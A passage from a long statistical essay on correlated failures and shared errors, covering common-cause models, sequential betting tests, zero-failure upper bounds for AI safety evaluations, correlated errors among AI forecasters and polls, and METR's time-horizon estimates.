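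All these methods avoid assumptions about dependence between components, but the Clopper–Pearson intervals still treat the tasks as independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for correlation between failures up to ten tasks apart in execution order and found design effects of at most 1.15. They then recomputed the floors for an assumed design effect of 1.5. The floor for the four workers fell from 41.2% to 38.5%, the largest drop among the seven cases they tried.

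That check covers only tasks that ran close together. The 717 tasks came from six generators, about 120 from each. The check is reassuring for a claim about tasks from these generators in the same mix. If the claim also covers other kinds of tasks, each generator is a cluster, and a design effect of 1.5 is large enough only if the intraclass correlation is no more than about 0.004. The guarantee also applies only to the models and arrangement that the tester measured, so it no longer holds after a model upgrade.

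### What do common-cause models add?

Engineers of nuclear plants and other safety systems had the same problem long before language models. They wanted to count redundant pumps and sensors as lowering the risk of failure, but a shared cause such as a design flaw or a flood can disable several at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study.

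The best-known model is Fleming's beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The model splits each component's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from events that make the whole group fail, and the rest occur independently. If a component fails with probability f, the common event has probability c = βf, and

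P(all m components fail) = c + (1 − c) × [(f − c)/(1 − c)]^m.

If each component fails 10% of the time (f) and 10% of those failures come from a shared cause (β), two components both fail 1.8% of the time. As the number of components m grows, the probability that they all fail independently approaches zero, but the probability of a shared failure, c, stays at 1%. Redundancy therefore can't bring the joint failure rate below 1%.

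The model gives a precise answer for any number of components from two numbers, but the assessor has to assume that a common cause always affects every component. The table compares this with a model in which a shared difficulty varies from task to task according to a beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor. Both models have the same single and pairwise failure rates.

| Components that all fail | Independence | Beta factor | Beta-distributed difficulty | Range compatible with single and pairwise rates |
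|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0% to 1.8% |

For five components the two models differ by a factor of 20, and pairwise data can't show which is right. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* makes the same point about a wider set of failure models. It sets them all to the same pairwise beta factor, so they agree on every pair and differ only in how joint failures grow with group size. The beta-factor model is the more conservative of the two in the table, but its estimate is still well below the worst case of 1.8%.

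Engineers can relax the assumption that a common cause affects every component. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the alpha-factor model, which has a separate parameter for the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Estimating these fractions requires data on joint failures, and the paper notes that engineers usually have very little of it, though they have plenty of data on single components.

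The assessor therefore often derives β from a description of the system. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses scoring schemes that turn qualitative features into a value of β. One scheme adds the features' contributions and another multiplies them. The schemes keep β within limits taken from earlier literature on hardware, and those limits probably would not suit language models.

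One can fit the model to the handoff experiment. For two components, c equals the covariance of their failures divided by the probability that neither fails. In the same-model condition, c is 0.216/0.597 ≈ 36%, which is 98% of the lower of the two agents' failure rates. With a model from a different vendor, that share is still 89%. Even allowing for errors that the first agent passes on, a β of 10% would have been a very poor guess for these agents.

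Tunctürk and colleagues used a version of the beta factor to vary the common cause of failure in their three-model vote. With no common cause, the estimate built from the separate models put the failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2%. The same method applied directly to 90 votes, of which one failed, gave 1.2% to 5.0%. Both estimates come from the same runs on nine substances, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be. When the team counted substances instead of runs, the range from the separate models widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, which is consistent with very different failure rates.

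A copula also gives a single value, 39.2% in the three-component example, by assuming the shape of the dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues report this value only as a diagnostic because its coverage drops sharply if the assumed shape is wrong. If the value is far above the certified floor, measuring more joint rates would probably help the tester a lot.

### Testing by betting

The intervals so far also assume that the tester chose the number of tasks in advance. A team that watches a running system and stops as soon as its success rate looks good enough will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Testing by betting lets the team check the results after every task and stop whenever it likes.

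Suppose the team wants to show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on success before each task. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each task multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − 0.8),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. For a system that succeeds exactly 80% of the time the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. For a worse system, the team loses on average. It certifies the system if its wealth ever reaches 20.

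If the true success rate is 80% or less, the team's wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Call this probability P, and suppose the team stops betting when its wealth reaches 20. Its average final wealth is then at least 20P. Fair or losing bets can't produce an average gain under any stopping rule, so 20P can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, which means P is at most 5%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their implementation on 8,000 simulated systems with a true success rate of exactly 80%, each running for up to 500 tasks. Across the six bet sizes they tried, the highest rate of false certificates was 4.7%.

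The size of the bet affects how often good systems pass, but not this guarantee. The paper reports average times to certification of 15 to 404 tasks, depending on the bet, and presents the longer times as the result of betting badly. But none of the simulated systems deserved a certificate, so these are average times to false certification. The bet that looked fastest, λ = 1.2375, loses 99% of the wealth on every failure, and would certify a system with a true success rate of 90% only about 28% of the time. With λ = 0.625, such a system would almost certainly be certified eventually, after about 83 tasks on average. A team that doesn't know the true rate can divide its starting wealth among several bet sizes. With ten equal shares, it will always have at least a tenth of the wealth it would have had by using only the best of them.

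The method uses only the outcome of the whole system, so the components can depend on each other in any way. It also tolerates some dependence between tasks, provided that a system that shouldn't be certified never has more than an 80% chance of success on the next task, given all the results so far. Runs of failures can make further failures more likely without invalidating the guarantee. The guarantee covers the whole history, so a certificate remains valid as a statement about that history even if the system later breaks down. In one test of the software, a certificate stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. A certificate is evidence that the chance of success exceeded 80% at some point, but most people would take it to mean more.

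An average success rate at or below the threshold is not enough to meet the requirement. In a counterexample from the paper, the threshold is 50% and a single coin toss decides every outcome, so the system always succeeds on heads and always fails on tails. Each task alone has a 50% chance of success, but after one success the next is certain. If each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, the wealth reaches 25.6 after eight tasks on heads, and the team issues a false certificate half of the time instead of 5%.

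A milder version could easily occur in practice. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks in half of its deployments and on 70% in the other half, for an average of 80%. A team that watches one of the better deployments will almost certainly certify it at the 80% threshold. The certificate is correct for that deployment but false as a claim that the average over deployments exceeds 80%, and about half of all teams would make that false claim. To test a claim about the average, the team should bet on only one task from each of many deployments.

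## What can be claimed when failures are rare or none were seen?

When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate and its textbook standard error are both zero, so the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample also has no failures. But finding no failures does limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

If outputs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

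p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent outputs fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. One observed failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

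*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. This also matters for model outputs. If a checker catches only 80% of failures, the rule gives an upper limit only on the rate of detected failures, and the tester has to divide that limit by 0.8 to get a limit for all failures.

### Four limits from one clean test

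Suppose a tester collects 10 outputs on each of 300 prompts and none of the 3,000 fails. The upper limit on the failure rate per output, for prompts like these, depends on what the tester assumes about outputs that share a prompt.

| Assumption | Chance that a prompt yields at least one failure | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are independent | 10p | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.3 | 4.3p | 0.23% |
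| ρ = 0.3, effective sample size used as n | 2.7p (implied) | 0.37% |
| None | at least p | 1.0% |

Let π be the chance that a prompt yields at least one failure in ten outputs. None of the 300 prompts in the test produced a failure, so with 95% confidence π is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%. The rows differ only in the conversion from π to p, the failure rate per output. Under independence, π is about ten times p, so p is at most 0.10%.

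Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that all ten outputs on a prompt succeed is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + 9)/(α + β + 9),

with α = 2.33p and β = 2.33(1 − p) when ρ = 0.3. For small p this is about 1 − 4.3p. Failures now come in bunches, so fewer prompts have any, and a clean prompt is weaker evidence of a low rate.

The tester gets the 0.37% by dividing 3,000 by the design effect of 3.7 and applying the rule of three to the resulting 811 outputs. This is only a rough approximation, though it happens to be cautious in this example. If outputs are independent given the prompt and ρ = 0.3, π can be anywhere from 3.2p to 7.3p, so the correct limit is between 0.14% and 0.31%. It is 0.31% if a few prompts fail about 30% of the time and the rest never fail. For that population, the beta-binomial limit of 0.23% would be too low, even with the right ρ.

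The last limit holds however outputs on the same prompt are related. A clean prompt has no failures and any other prompt has at most ten, so the average number of failures per prompt is at most 10π. That average is also 10p, whatever the dependence, so p ≤ π. The two are equal if every prompt either always fails or never does.

One output on each of the 300 prompts would have given the same 1.0% limit, so the other 2,700 outputs don't lower the guaranteed limit. With 3,000 prompts and one output on each, the limit would be 0.10% without any assumption about ρ. These limits require the prompts to be independent. If the 300 prompts came from 30 templates, the guaranteed limit would be 9.5%.

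The tester can't choose between these rows by estimating ρ from a clean test, because both mean squares in the usual estimate are zero, which makes it 0/0. The likelihood doesn't identify ρ either. If the failure rate is zero, a clean test has probability 1 for any ρ, and for any given positive rate, a clean test becomes more likely as ρ increases. A value such as 0.3 has to come from elsewhere, perhaps an earlier model or a more common type of failure, but rare failures may not cluster in the same way.

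*Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which children had repeated dental treatments. No child had a treatment-related adverse event, so the researchers couldn't estimate the correlation between treatments of the same child. Instead, they reported upper limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the 3,000 outputs, using the effective sample size, the same correlations give upper limits of 0.10%, 0.55% and 1.0% on the failure rate. Reporting all three limits seems better than guessing one correlation.

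### Four flagged prompts out of 328

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to published safety tests. Seeing no harmful output on 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output, and seeing none on 2,100 gives 0.14%. A model that isn't safe enough can still be likely to get a clean result. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 independent prompts finds no harmful output 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

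The paper also compares how well a result with no failures distinguishes between two possible failure rates. Seeing no harm on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. These figures treat the prompts as independent, but the paper notes that many benchmarks build their prompts from a modest number of templates.

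Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 provides a worked example. Four of 328 prompts produced at least one response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were rated harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive single responses.

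The number of flagged prompts still limits the rate per response. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts had between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample. For the wider population, p can't exceed π, as before, and it can't be less than π/5, because every flagged prompt has at least one harmful response. Dividing the lower end of the interval for π by five and keeping the upper end puts the rate per response between 0.07% and 3.1%. Reporting the number of harmful responses for each flagged prompt would have narrowed this range. The card does say that the attack disrupted the model in about half of the responses to one flagged prompt, which is a sign of clustering.

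The paper reviewed nine such disclosures. Only one result came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the disclosures included information about dependence. The paper's reporting template has fields for the number of outputs per prompt, an estimate or upper bound for ρ, and an interval from a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations. When a test finds no failures, the beta-binomial model needs a ρ from outside the data, and generalised estimating equations give a standard error of zero, so the guaranteed limit is safer to report.

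The template also includes what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred attacks, each adapted to the model's last reply, has run one trial. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of such a campaign is still 45%. The five failures may still be good evidence of safety if the same procedure reliably succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and usually fails against a safe one.

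### What if the tests themselves are correlated?

The guaranteed limit of 1.0% assumes that the 300 prompts are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let an assessor doubt this. Their model has two parameters, the failure probability p and the probability γ that a failure follows a failure. The chance that n tests in a row succeed is

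(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − γ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If γ = p, the tests are independent and the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If γ = 1, every test repeats the first result, so the chance is 1 − p however many tests there are.

The assessor states a prior distribution for the failure probability p, and the probabilities that successive tests are positively or negatively correlated. Many joint distributions of p and γ fit these statements. Salako and Zhao prove which of them gives the lowest probability that p is below a required bound after n tests without a failure. Their bound is 1 in 10,000, a target for a protection system at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B. The table uses one of their priors, which gives the system a 63% chance of meeting the bound before testing, and assumes a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated.

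| Clean tests | Probability of meeting the bound, assuming independence | Lowest probability with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

More clean tests can lower the probability because p is always above zero under this prior, so if the tests are independent, a failure has to appear eventually. The chance that the tests are independent, the system meets the bound and 100,000 tests are clean is about 9%. In the worst case, the 5% doubt is all assigned to a system that misses the bound and whose tests all give the same result, and that system would almost certainly pass every test too. The probability that the system meets the bound is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05) ≈ 65%. Salako and Zhao mention that tests might all give the same result because they are all too easy or because the check that should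 detect failures is broken.

Doubt about whether test results are negatively correlated makes almost no difference to what can be claimed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a long run of tests without failures is itself evidence against negative correlation.

The lowest probability falls towards zero only under a harsh worst case and only if the assessor rules out a flawless system. If the assessor gave a 10% chance to a failure probability of exactly zero, the lowest probability would settle at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 67%. Giving that 10% chance may be reasonable for a small control program but is hard to defend for a language model that samples its words at random. The statistical model also assumes the same correlation between all neighbouring tests, and the theorem covers only tests without failures. I take the result mainly as a reason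 to check the tests, because past some point, running the checker on outputs known to be bad is more useful than getting another 10,000 clean results.

### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

A prior can also bring in evidence from other tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. It models the success rates of subdomains in the same domain as draws from a shared beta distribution, so results in one subdomain shift the estimates for the others. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters instead of exact values, and the method reports the highest and lowest estimates over all priors in those ranges.

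When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. In a simpler version with a single domain, 300 independent tasks and no failures, a beta prior with β = 1 gives a 95% upper limit of 0.19% if α = 0.1 and 1.6% if α = 2. An assessor who finds both priors reasonable should report both limits.

The method also estimates the chance that the next n tasks all succeed. For a given average failure rate, uncertainty about p raises this chance, as the mixture of easy and hard tasks did for the 100-step agent.

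The approach assumes that tasks are drawn independently and each run in a fresh session, that domains are independent of each other, and that the assessor knows how often users request each type of task. The last assumption can matter more than the statistics. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Its overall success rate is about 87% if 90% of requests resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but about 59% if those proportions are reversed. The experiments had success rates from 42% to 91%, so they don't show how well the approach works when failures are rare.

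### Searching where failures concentrate

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million independent outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by sampling more often where the model tends to fail. The tests used school mathematics templates with varying names and numbers, and each template had about 100,000 versions. A failure meant that the majority answer was wrong when the model answered the same question several times. For one model and template, 82% of failures involved the fraction 2/7.

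1. Draw questions with all values equally likely, and collect the failures.
2. Make the values that are common among the failures more likely, and repeat for ten rounds.
3. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that no question becomes too unlikely.
4. Draw questions from the mixture, and weight each failure by its question's original probability divided by its new one.

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 5% of questions contain a troublesome value and account for 80% of failures. If the tester draws such questions half the time, each failure on them counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each failure on any other question counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is about 46% of what uniform sampling would give. The reduction is modest because the other 20% of failures now carry large weights.

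Most of the measured savings were modest too. The method typically needed between a tenth and a half as many questions as uniform sampling, and in a few cases it saved nothing. The largest saving, a factor of 156, came from one model on one template. The estimates did separate models that all looked nearly perfect, such as three whose failure rates on one template were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

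The team sampled repeatedly from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question and checked coverage against the failure rate in that pool. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from having so few answers to each question. The results also include only settings in which the 99% intervals had coverage between 98% and 100%, so they don't show how often the method's coverage is too low.

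A search like this uses the failures it finds to update its sampling distribution. If a round finds none, the distribution doesn't change, and the tester has to fall back on the exact binomial limit. For templates without failures, the team reported a 99% interval from 0 to 0.00053% based on a million draws. But these were repeated draws of the same stored answers, so they are much weaker evidence than a million fresh outputs would have been.

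### The same average, different bad days

Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a day and 0.1% of them fail on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of requests, which here gives ten a day. This average is correct even if failures depend on each other, provided that the test prompts resemble real requests. However, the chance of many failures on the same day does depend on how the failures are related.

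| Failure rate from day to day | No failures | 20 or more | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| Varies, with an exponential distribution | 9% | 15% | 0.007% |
| 10% on one day in 100, otherwise zero | 99% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, the correlation between two outputs from the same day is only 0.001. A test with a few thousand outputs would be unlikely to detect a correlation that small, but with 10,000 outputs a day it gives a design effect of 11. In the bottom row, the correlation is 0.1, and a bad day has about 1,000 failures.

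*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how this could happen to a company that accepts liability for its software's mistakes. One failure mode in a shared model could trigger claims on all the company's contracts at once. Insurers have methods for such risks, but the paper points out that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the dependence. It suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as substitutes.

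The average alone limits how often very bad days can occur, without any such estimate. If ten outputs fail per day on average, 1,000 or more can fail on at most 1% of days, because more frequent bad days would push the average above ten. The bottom row is close to this worst case.

A tester who runs all 300 prompts on one day would probably miss the problem in the bottom row, because 99% of days have no failures. The 1.0% limit then applies only to that day's failure rate, and the whole test counts as a single cluster of evidence about other days. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur on at most 1% of days, the tester would need to see no failures on about 300 independently chosen days, with enough outputs per day to detect a bad day.

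## What does shared error do to forecasts?

Averaging several forecasts cancels the errors that differ between forecasters and keeps the errors they share. AI models seem to share much of their error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, with an average of 0.77.

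Each question is a cluster with one output per model. If the three models' errors are equally large and ρ = 0.77 for every pair, the effective sample size of their forecasts is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2. The limit for any number of such models is 1/ρ ≈ 1.3, which Spiro mistakenly gives as the value for three. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias because it is calculated from each model's errors relative to their own mean, and averaging the forecasts doesn't remove it.

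### Shared mistakes or shared outcomes?

Spiro queried the models in 2025 about events dating back to 2019, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. After the 154 flagged questions were removed, the average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78.

This check can't show much about the correlation. On the flagged questions all three errors are close to zero, so dropping these questions raises the variances and covariances by about the same factor, and their ratio hardly changes. The rule also misses questions whose answer only one or two models had seen, and such leaks would probably make the measured correlation too low.

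A more basic problem is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two models both forecast the exact probability of every event, their errors have a correlation of 1, because chance decides each outcome and affects both errors equally. If each forecast also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04), and chance gives the outcomes an average variance of 0.12, the correlation is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75, even though the models' mistakes are independent.

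The human forecasters on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much of the 0.77 correlation is due to luck. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the crowd's error was unavoidable and unrelated to the models' departures from the crowd, the rest of the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. So the models do seem to share mistakes, but fewer than a correlation of 0.77 suggests. The effective panel size of 1.2 still describes how little averaging reduces the scatter of the errors, because averaging can't remove luck.

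A forecaster's value to a panel therefore depends on its correlation with the other members as well as its own accuracy. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested every way to allocate up to five samples among a pool of AI forecasters on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest member of the best panel to replace because it had a low correlation with the others.

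### An interval from the spread of the panel

Suppose three models forecast next year's inflation at 2.8%, 3.0% and 3.2%. The forecasts' standard deviation is 0.2 points and the t multiplier for 2 degrees of freedom is 4.30, so the usual 95% interval is 3.0% ± 0.5 points.

The spread shows only how far the models differ from each other. Split each error into a part that all models share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The sample variance of the forecasts estimates (1 − ρ)σ², because the shared part moves every forecast equally. But the variance of the panel's average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of

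√[(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)],

which is 3.3 for three forecasts at ρ = 0.77. A correct interval for inflation would be about ± 1.7 points. If the errors are normal, the coverage of the usual interval is the probability that a t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom stays within the multiplier divided by this factor.

| Forecasts | Effective panel size | Coverage of the usual 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
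| 3 | 1.18 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.23 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 29% |
| 30 | 1.29 | 16% |

Coverage falls as the panel grows because the usual standard error becomes more badly understated and the t multiplier shrinks. From three forecasts to thirty, the factor by which the standard error is too small rises from 3.3 to about 10, and the multiplier drops from 4.30 to 2.05. The value ρ = 0.77 comes from yes-or-no questions, and ρ could well be lower for quantities such as inflation. At ρ = 0.5, coverage would be 84% for three forecasts and 28% for thirty. The panel contains no information about ρ, so a correct interval requires an estimate of ρ from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known.

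### Many questions, few events

Forecasts on different questions can share errors as well. A forecasting tournament may include questions about who becomes finance minister, whether a treaty survives and whether a tax rises, and one election result may settle all three. Shared errors matter most when someone claims that one forecaster is better than another.

A test might have 100 questions whose answers depend on ten independent events, with ten questions per event. Forecaster A gives every event a 70% chance, and forecaster B gives every event a 50% chance. The true chance is 60%. If an event happens, A's squared error is 0.09 and B's is 0.25, so A does better by 0.16 on each of that event's ten questions. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.49 and 0.25, so A does worse by 0.24 on each. Since 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.4 × 0.24, the two forecasters have the same average squared error in the long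 run.

A tester who treats the 100 score differences as independent will find a significant winner unless exactly six events happen, so the false positive rate is 75%. This is higher than the 54% given by the coverage formula for a design effect of 10, because five or seven events are already enough for significance. Averaging the differences within each event and using a t interval for ten observations lowers the false positive rate to 6%.

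When two forecasters disagree about an event, its outcome determines which of them scores better on every question that depends on it. Comparing them on the same questions doesn't remove this shared error, even though pairing by prompt usually removes shared difficulty. Scoring an open question every day can also add hundreds of scores that all depend on a single outcome.

### Forecast periods that overlap

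Someone who forecasts each week what a price will be four weeks later also produces correlated scores. Two forecasts made a week apart have three weeks in common, so a surprise in those weeks affects both. If each week adds an independent amount of the same variance to the score difference between two forecasters, differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The design effect for a long series is then

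1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4.

Overlap between forecast periods generally multiplies the variance of the average difference by the number of periods in the horizon. A 95% interval that assumes independence would therefore have 67% coverage for weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead, and 43% for monthly forecasts made a year ahead.

The standard correction is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let d̄ be the average of T score differences, and let γⱼ be the sample covariance between differences j periods apart (γ₀ is their variance). For forecasts made h periods ahead,

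SE² = [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)]/T,

and the tester compares d̄/SE with ± 1.96. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h or more periods apart have no period in common. With 100 weekly forecasts, γ₀ = 0.04 and the correlations above, the naive standard error is 0.02 and the corrected one is 0.04. A lead of 0.05 is 2.5 standard errors before the correction and 1.25 after it.

The test needs a series much longer than the forecast horizon. In a short series, the covariance estimates are poor, and their sum can be negative. A common remedy is to give covariances at longer gaps less weight, which guarantees an estimated variance of at least zero but usually leaves it somewhat too small. The test also assumes that dependence ends when the overlap does, but a war or a recession can affect forecasts for years. If several questions share each date, the tester should first average their differences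 by date. Tournament questions rarely follow a regular schedule, so grouping them by event is usually more practical.

### Polls that miss together

Election polling offers a long record of forecasts with shared errors and known outcomes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared the results of 608 US state-level races with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of those races. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error imply.

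| Race | Typical error if voters were sampled at random | Actual typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% |
| President | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

The coverage formula, with the squared ratio of the two errors as the design effect, gives 71%, 71% and 88%.

Some of the extra error is ordinary scatter. Many pollsters weight their respondents but calculate the margin of error as if they hadn't, and for some leading polls the weighting alone should raise the standard error by 30%. But extra scatter can't explain why whole averages of polls missed. When the team simulated unbiased polls with twice the random variance, the simulated averages were still closer to the election results than the real averages were. Their statistical model estimates the error shared by all polls of a race,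 which averaged 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. Different pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects all of them.

If the shared errors are roughly normal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors of two polls of the same Senate race. Any number of such polls then gives at most about as much information as two independent ones. Within a state, the shared errors for different offices were also correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50.

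Doubling the stated margin does not account for shared error at every sample size. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post about the polling study, a reader objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, and one of the study's authors agreed that the factor of two was only a convenient summary. A poll of 10,000 people has a much smaller stated margin than a poll of 600 but may have the same shared error.

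### The forecasts of 2016

Just before the 2016 US presidential election, several forecasters with nearly the same polls gave Donald Trump very different chances of winning. The polling site FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%, while others that the *New York Times* tracked gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. FiveThirtyEight later wrote that the most important reason for the difference was its assumption that polling errors are correlated, both within a state and between similar states.

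Shared error can have a large effect on a joint probability. If a candidate needs to win three states and has a 25% chance in each, the chance of winning all three is 1.6% when the polling errors are independent. It rises to 25% when the polls in all three states miss by the same amount in the same direction.

Sam Wang's forecast for the Princeton Election Consortium was at the other extreme, and for some time had given Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance. Two days before the vote, Wang explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016) that after combining the state polls, he had only one number left to choose, the likely size of the error that all of them shared. He put Clinton's lead at 2.6 points and used a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom for the error. For different error sizes, that formula gives the following.

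| Assumed shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 5 points | 68% |

Wang argued that the movement of the combined lead over the campaign revealed the effect of correlated error, but an error that stays constant throughout a campaign produces no movement, just as a shared error produces no spread in a panel. He also relied on the small misses in a few earlier elections. After the vote, he wrote in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) that he had misjudged the correlated error by a factor of five. According to a later post on the Princeton Election Consortium site, the 2020 forecast would assume a shared error of two points. The same assumption would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016, according to the post, though that calculation starts from a smaller final lead of 1.1 points.

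Shared error can also enter through data other than polls. Gelman (2016) had worked on an election forecast that allowed for correlated errors between states. When he and a colleague updated it with early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those tallies as independent, so their estimated probability of a Clinton win came out too close to 100%.

The forecasts differed in more than their treatment of correlated error. FiveThirtyEight also allowed more uncertainty because about 12% of voters were undecided or favoured other candidates, compared with 3% in 2012. Although fifty states voted, the election provides little more evidence for judging forecasters than a single event would. Trump's victory was at least 29 times as likely under the 29% forecast as under one below 1%, which is strong evidence against the latter. It was only about twice as likely under the 29% forecast as under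 a 15% forecast, which is weak evidence for favouring the first.

### How long a task can an AI model complete?

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, publishes estimates of models' time horizons, which people often use to predict progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation and tests how much the result depends on the method.

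The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls with length. A task counts less if its family is large. For the interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. The interval therefore allows for the chance that another set of families would have suited the model better or worse. METR considers this the largest uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite, puts the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the estimate. With the earlier, smaller suite it was 4.4 times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier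 AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, still listed version 1.1 as current in August 2026.

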